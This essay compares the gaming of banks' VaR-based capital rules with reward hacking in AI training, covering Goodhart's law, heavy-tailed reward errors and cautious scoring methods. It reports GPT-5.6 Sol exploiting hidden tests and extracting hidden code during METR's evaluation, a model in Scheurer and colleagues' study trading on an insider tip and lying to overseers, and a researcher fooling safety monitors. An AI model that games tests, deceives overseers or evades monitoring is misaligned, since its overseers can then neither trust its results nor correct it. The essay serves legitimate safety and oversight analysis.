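Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. The highest-scoring wrong answers catch up with the highest-scoring correct ones at about 260 samples. If a penalty reduces the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.2 and changes nothing else, they catch up at about 270,000. An experiment that stopped at 12,500 samples, as Coste and colleagues' did, would not detect the later decline. The delay solves the problem in practice for someone who will never draw more than a few hundred samples. It is less reassuring for reinforcement learning, which can move a model much further from its starting point.

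Postponement depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than before, even with a KL penalty. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size.

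Suppose an answer has a 1/t² chance of scoring more than t because of an error. One answer in a trillion then scores more than a million. Such answers score two million on average, so a model that gives them 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 2,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.02, so the penalty hardly matters. With still rarer answers, the gain can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. This does not happen with normally distributed errors, because extreme scores become rare so fast that the penalty outgrows the gain.

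Taking the minimum of three reward models helps here if their errors are independent. The chance that all three mistakenly give an answer more than a million points is then one in 10^36, instead of one in 10^12 for a single model. The strategy still works in theory, since the KL divergence rises only to about 0.075, but no training run would ever find such an answer by chance. If the models share the error, the chance stays at one in 10^12 and taking the minimum doesn't help.

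The errors looked light-tailed when Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models, so this failure is more of a concern for future reward models than for present ones. Best-of-n sampling is also less exposed to it than reinforcement learning. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n sampling avoids the most severe form of the failure for a class of tails heavier than the normal distribution's, though the class excludes tails as heavy as the 1/t² in the example.

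Some newer methods adjust the degree of caution to the scores. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) does this for each question, based on how the highest scores are distributed. Nobody has to check the answers, but it is impossible to tell from the distribution alone whether the top answers are good. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes comparing the ranking by score with known outcomes and using the result to decide how many samples to draw. This requires someone to establish which answers are correct, which is work that reward models were meant to save.

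## What the bank case does and does not show about AI

Experiments on reward models show that optimisation can defeat a cautious score, and the banks look like a precedent on a much larger scale. An argument from banks to AI needs three premises:

- The cautious measure sometimes gives a worse option a better score.
- The optimiser, whether a bank or a training procedure, can reach such options and gains by choosing them.
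- The search for them is faster than the correction of the measure.

If all three are true, harm can grow while the measure still looks prudent.

### When a cautious score is too high

A wrong ranking alone can't cause serious harm. Suppose a cautious score never exceeds an answer's true quality. If training raises the score from 5 to 7, true quality may fall from 10 to 7, but no lower. For quality to collapse while the score rises, the score must overstate the quality of some answers, which means it isn't cautious about them.

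In both the bank and reward model examples, the conservative measure was still too optimistic. The desk that sold two puts had to hold $18 million of capital, three times its VaR, but could lose $46 million. The padded answer scored at least 7 with all three reward models but was worth only 3.

The damage from such errors depends on how large they can get compared with real differences in quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) links Goodhart's law mathematically to the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, to how likely very large gaps are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes later results in which whether the law holds depends on which has the thicker tail, the goal or the gap.

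For example, a score might be the sum of true quality and an independent error. If quality exceeds t with probability 1/t² and the error follows the standard normal distribution, almost every score above 10 belongs to an excellent answer, because an error above 6 occurs only about once in a billion answers. If we swap the two distributions, almost every score above 10 belongs to an ordinary answer with a huge error. Optimising the score equally hard therefore improves true quality in the first case but not in the second.

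### Reaching the errors

Banks had several ways to make their measures understate risk. UBS bought assets that its model treated as nearly riskless, JPMorgan replaced its model, and German banks took on borrowers whose risk they underestimated. Banks also had an incentive to do this, and they seem to have understated VaR most when capital was scarcest.

Training automatically rewards a model for exploiting errors that inflate a proxy's score, because it makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Finding those errors is harder, since training can reinforce only outputs the model produces. If an exploit appears in one answer in a trillion and a training run samples ten million answers, the chance that it appears even once is about one in 100,000. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits the search further by making the model less likely to produce outputs that were rare to begin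 with.

This protection is weaker against a system that can inspect its surroundings and work out how people will score it, since it doesn't have to find the exploit by chance. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, saw this when it gave software tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

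### The race between search and correction

When an AI program exploits a set of rules, it can be hard to keep up by patching them. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, describe EURISKO, an early AI program that Douglas Lenat entered in a naval wargame in the 1980s. It beat its human competitors by sinking its own slowest ships, which kept the rest of the fleet manoeuvrable. It won three times in a row, and the organisers changed the rules after each victory. They stopped it only by telling Lenat that he and his program were no longer welcome.

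The average number of uncorrected flaws is the rate at which the optimiser finds them multiplied by the average time each takes to fix. If the optimiser finds a new flaw every four weeks and each takes a year to fix, an average of 13 are uncorrected at any time. If each takes a week to fix, the average is 0.25.

Bank regulators were slow to replace VaR. By 2013 the Basel Committee had proposed replacing it, yet some British banks may still be using it in 2027. Someone training a language model can have people check fresh answers, correct the reward model and start again, without waiting for a recession or an international agreement. But this speed helps only with errors that people can recognise. People can spot a wrong answer to a school maths problem in a minute, but bad advice on a ten-year investment may take as long to detect as a bad loan.

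The argument therefore shows only what can happen. Caution can still help, since a charge of three times VaR left a cushion even after understatements of the size that Begley and colleagues estimated.

### Matching the parts

| Banking | Nearest counterpart in AI training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on VaR | Margin subtracted for uncertainty | The multiplier is the same for every position, but the margin varies |
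| Losses beyond the VaR cutoff | Errors that all the reward models share | VaR leaves these losses out by design |
| A bank's choice of its own model | An AI system's influence over its scorer | The trainer normally chooses the scorer |

The multiplier differs from an uncertainty margin in AI because it cancels out when a bank compares two positions, so it can't change which one the bank prefers. An uncertainty margin can change which option an AI prefers, because it takes more off the score of a poorly understood option. The closest bank rule to such a margin is the separate charge in the FRTB for prices with too few trades. The result about multipliers applies to AI only where competing answers have the same margin, as the padded and correct answers did.

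Another difference is that VaR describes how widely outcomes vary, while a confidence bound allows for uncertainty about the true average. A desk whose daily results have a standard deviation of $4.3 million has a VaR of $10 million however much data the bank collects. With 100 times as much data, the margin around an estimated average shrinks to a tenth of its size.

This makes a confidence bound easier to improve, but the bound can still miss rare disasters. Suppose an AI agent can take an action that earns 1 point in 99.9% of cases and loses 500 points in the rest. Its average value is 0.499. After a million trials, a margin of three standard errors is about 0.05, so the lower bound is about 0.45. The action therefore scores higher than a safe one that always earns 0.4. Expected shortfall at 97.5%, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, would be 19 points. A developer who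 cares about disasters needs a measure of the tail as well as a margin for uncertainty.

### Who controls the measure, and who wants it to be right

Banks supplied the models used to measure their own risk, and many wanted a low figure. A language model does not choose its reward model, so ordinary training has no direct counterpart to a bank that lowers its VaR by choosing a shorter data sample. The trainer wants to know where the reward model is wrong, since a language model that pads its answers is a worse product. The trainer's interest in accuracy is the best reason to expect reward models to do better than VaR did.

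An AI system is not always separate from the measure used to score it. A system that finds hidden test code gains some influence over its score, and one that learns to flatter the people who compare answers affects the data used to train the next reward model.

Training also has no intent. JPMorgan's staff knew about the limit breach and wanted a model that would end it, whereas a training procedure only makes some outputs more likely. This difference matters more for blame than for the outcome. The winner's curse could leave German banks holding many loans whose risk they had underestimated, even if every loan officer was honest, and selecting AI outputs by score can favor underestimated risks in the same way.

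Selection in AI also involves far more options than the banks had. Suppose all the options are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed errors. If a bank picks the best-scoring of three permitted data lengths, that score will be too favorable by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Picking the best-scoring of 12,500 answers, as Coste and colleagues did, raises the average error to 3.9 standard deviations.

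### Correcting for manipulation in advance

Charles Goodhart has since applied his own law to machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a statistician who fits a formula to past data that nobody has manipulated, then publishes it. People then alter their data to get a more favorable prediction, much as a company might make its accounts look stronger to improve its credit score. The statistician knows how much it costs people to alter their data.

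In the simplest case, the formula multiplies one item of data by a weight b. Altering the item by an amount a raises the prediction by b × a and costs

(c / 2) × a²,

where c measures how expensive it is to alter. The best choice is a = b/c, which raises the prediction by b²/c. With b = 2 and c = 4, everyone alters the item by 0.5 and gains 1 point. The statistician can then subtract 1 from every prediction, and the predictions are as accurate as before. People still pay to alter their data, because anyone who stopped would lose the point without getting it back.

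If the cost of altering data depends on the percentage change, the statistician has to reduce the weight instead. More generally, Hennessy and Goodhart propose working out how people would respond to each candidate formula, adding the altered data to the training set, and choosing the formula that then predicts best. Retraining a reward model against a search for high-scoring answers is similar.

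The VaR multiplier could make the same kind of correction. If every bank reported 80% of its true VaR, a multiplier of 3.75 would restore the capital that a multiplier of 3 should have produced. But banks did not all understate VaR by the same percentage, so a uniform correction requires too much capital from honest banks and too little from the worst offenders. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which such differences make it impossible to remove the bias.

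The analysis also supports combining different models. Suppose a second formula puts its weight of 2 on a different data item. Averaging the two formulas puts a weight of 1 on each item. People then alter each item by 0.25, and the total distortion falls from 1 point to 0.5. If both formulas use the same item, averaging changes nothing. Ensembles of reward models likewise worked better when their members differed more.

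The assumption that the statistician knows how hard manipulation is is difficult to apply to AI. Nobody knows in advance how hard it will be for a language model to exploit a particular flaw, and it may be easier for a more capable model.

### AI that searches the capital rules

Daníelsson and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada now write about a more direct connection, banks using AI to look for gaps in the rules. Their *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that finds ways to borrow, perhaps through derivatives, that have the same economic effect but are treated differently under the leverage ratio. The same systems could write the reports that supervisors read. In his course slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Daníelsson calls this kind of lawful gaming "adversarial compliance". He considers the rules for individual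 banks an unusually good target because they are known and change slowly.

A supervisor also loses some control over incentives. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann argue that fines and lost bonuses don't deter an algorithm. That argument is limited because a fine still costs the bank money, and the bank can change what its AI system maximises. Their point that banks generally can't explain how the system makes decisions is harder to answer, because banks may then not know what to change.

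The argument about AI rests mostly on inference from how banks behaved in the past. In the main experiment cited, by Scheurer and colleagues, a language model was instructed that insider trading was unacceptable. It traded on an insider tip anyway and lied about it to its overseers. This is evidence that a model may break a rule under pressure to make money, which is different from finding a lawful way around one.

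### Developers who test their own systems

The closest parallel to banks' internal models is the way AI developers judge whether their own systems are dangerous. Some set capability thresholds and promise stricter safeguards for any system that reaches one. The developer designs the tests, runs them and benefits from a low result, because stricter safeguards cost money and can delay a release. Banks had the same conflict of interest, which is mostly absent when a developer trains a reward model.

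A 2026 Illinois law lets large AI developers define both their risk thresholds and the tests for them. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Banks had less freedom under the 1996 rule, because the Basel Committee fixed the 99% level, the ten-day period and the minimum multiplier.

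METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluation's result can depend on one choice of method, in this case how to treat cheating. METR used more than 100 coding tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup.

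| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as success instead of failure raises the estimate by a factor of more than 20, whereas JPMorgan's new model changed its VaR by a factor of 2. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which produces the lower estimate. That is cautious when people are deciding whether to rely on a system, but it can understate the risk when they are judging whether the system is dangerous. A developer that wants to stay below a danger threshold would therefore prefer the lower estimate. Counting cheating as success can overstate ability, because a model that extracts the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task.

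METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. There is no sign that the company hid the problem. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's system card acknowledged cheating. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company.

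METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would resemble a bank that shrinks its balance sheet for the last day of the quarter. METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. The banks' record before 2007 was similarly ambiguous, because the near absence of exceptions could have reflected either conservative risk models or just quiet markets. METR thinks settling the question for AI requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a pre-release test does not provide.

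### What an outside audit can add

METR's evaluation was external but not fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report because METR had received confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on the confidential information. METR therefore does not want the public to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

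From 2028, the Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance and internal controls, which the California and New York laws do not, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work.

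Under the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, the developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The public gets a redacted report. During debate, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then clarified who qualifies, but the industry group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions.

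Mariathasan and Merrouche found that risk weights fell less in countries with stricter external audits, which gives some reason for optimism. But the required audit report covers whether the developer has complied, not whether its thresholds are strict enough. An auditor could find perfect compliance with a framework that leaves out the main danger, just as a supervisor could have recalculated a bank's VaR correctly and missed the losses beyond it. The law also bans materially false statements about risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This exemption rightly protects honest mistakes, but it could also protect a company that picks the most convenient of several defensible methods.

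### Lessons for designing cautious measures

The German results suggest checking the outputs that optimisation selects, separately from the data used to approve the scorer. Banks' models stayed the same after approval, but the new loans were riskier than the models predicted. In AI training, people could judge random samples of answers from the model being trained, throughout training. Rare failures take many more checks to find. If 1% of answers are bad, 300 checks have a 95% chance of including one, but if one in 10,000 is bad, the same chance requires about 30,000 checks. People will also miss errors that they share with the reward model, such as a liking for long lists.

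A developer that changes a test should keep running the old one for a while. At JPMorgan, the old model would have kept showing the limit breach. Comparing the two results would also draw attention to mistakes that happen to give a welcome result. Running both tests requires some extra computing and leaves the developer with a second figure to explain. It would not help with a danger that both tests omit, as at UBS, and an old test stops being useful once every new system gets nearly full marks.

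A crude limit can catch some risks that a refined measure misses. A cap on the face value of UBS's mortgage securities would have worked without anyone estimating their risk. AI developers could limit how far training moves a model from its starting point, or which actions it can take without human approval, however well it scores. Such limits also block harmless improvements, just as flat risk weights penalise loans to safe companies. The optimiser may also shift to something the limit doesn't count, as some banks did when they took more risk because the leverage ratio constrained them.

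Penalties need more care in AI than in banking. The surcharge on VaR was too small to deter large understatements, and a bigger one might have deterred more of them. In AI, training against detected exploits also favours those that escape detection. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. That reasoning can be valuable evidence of misbehaviour. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who played the part of an AI model and fooled existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Developers should therefore keep at least one detector out of training, even though this means tolerating some misbehaviour that training could have removed.

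Keeping parts of a test secret makes it harder to optimise against, and Danielsson and Uthemann suggest deliberate ambiguity in the tasks that regulators use to assess financial AI. Secrecy is a limited defence, since banks hedged against the Federal Reserve's stress test without seeing its models. It also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. An auditor with full access could look for these mistakes on the public's behalf, but would need different tools from the developer's. Danielsson warns that a supervisor who uses the same AI model as the banks will have the same blind spots, and may take agreement with the banks as evidence that there is no problem.
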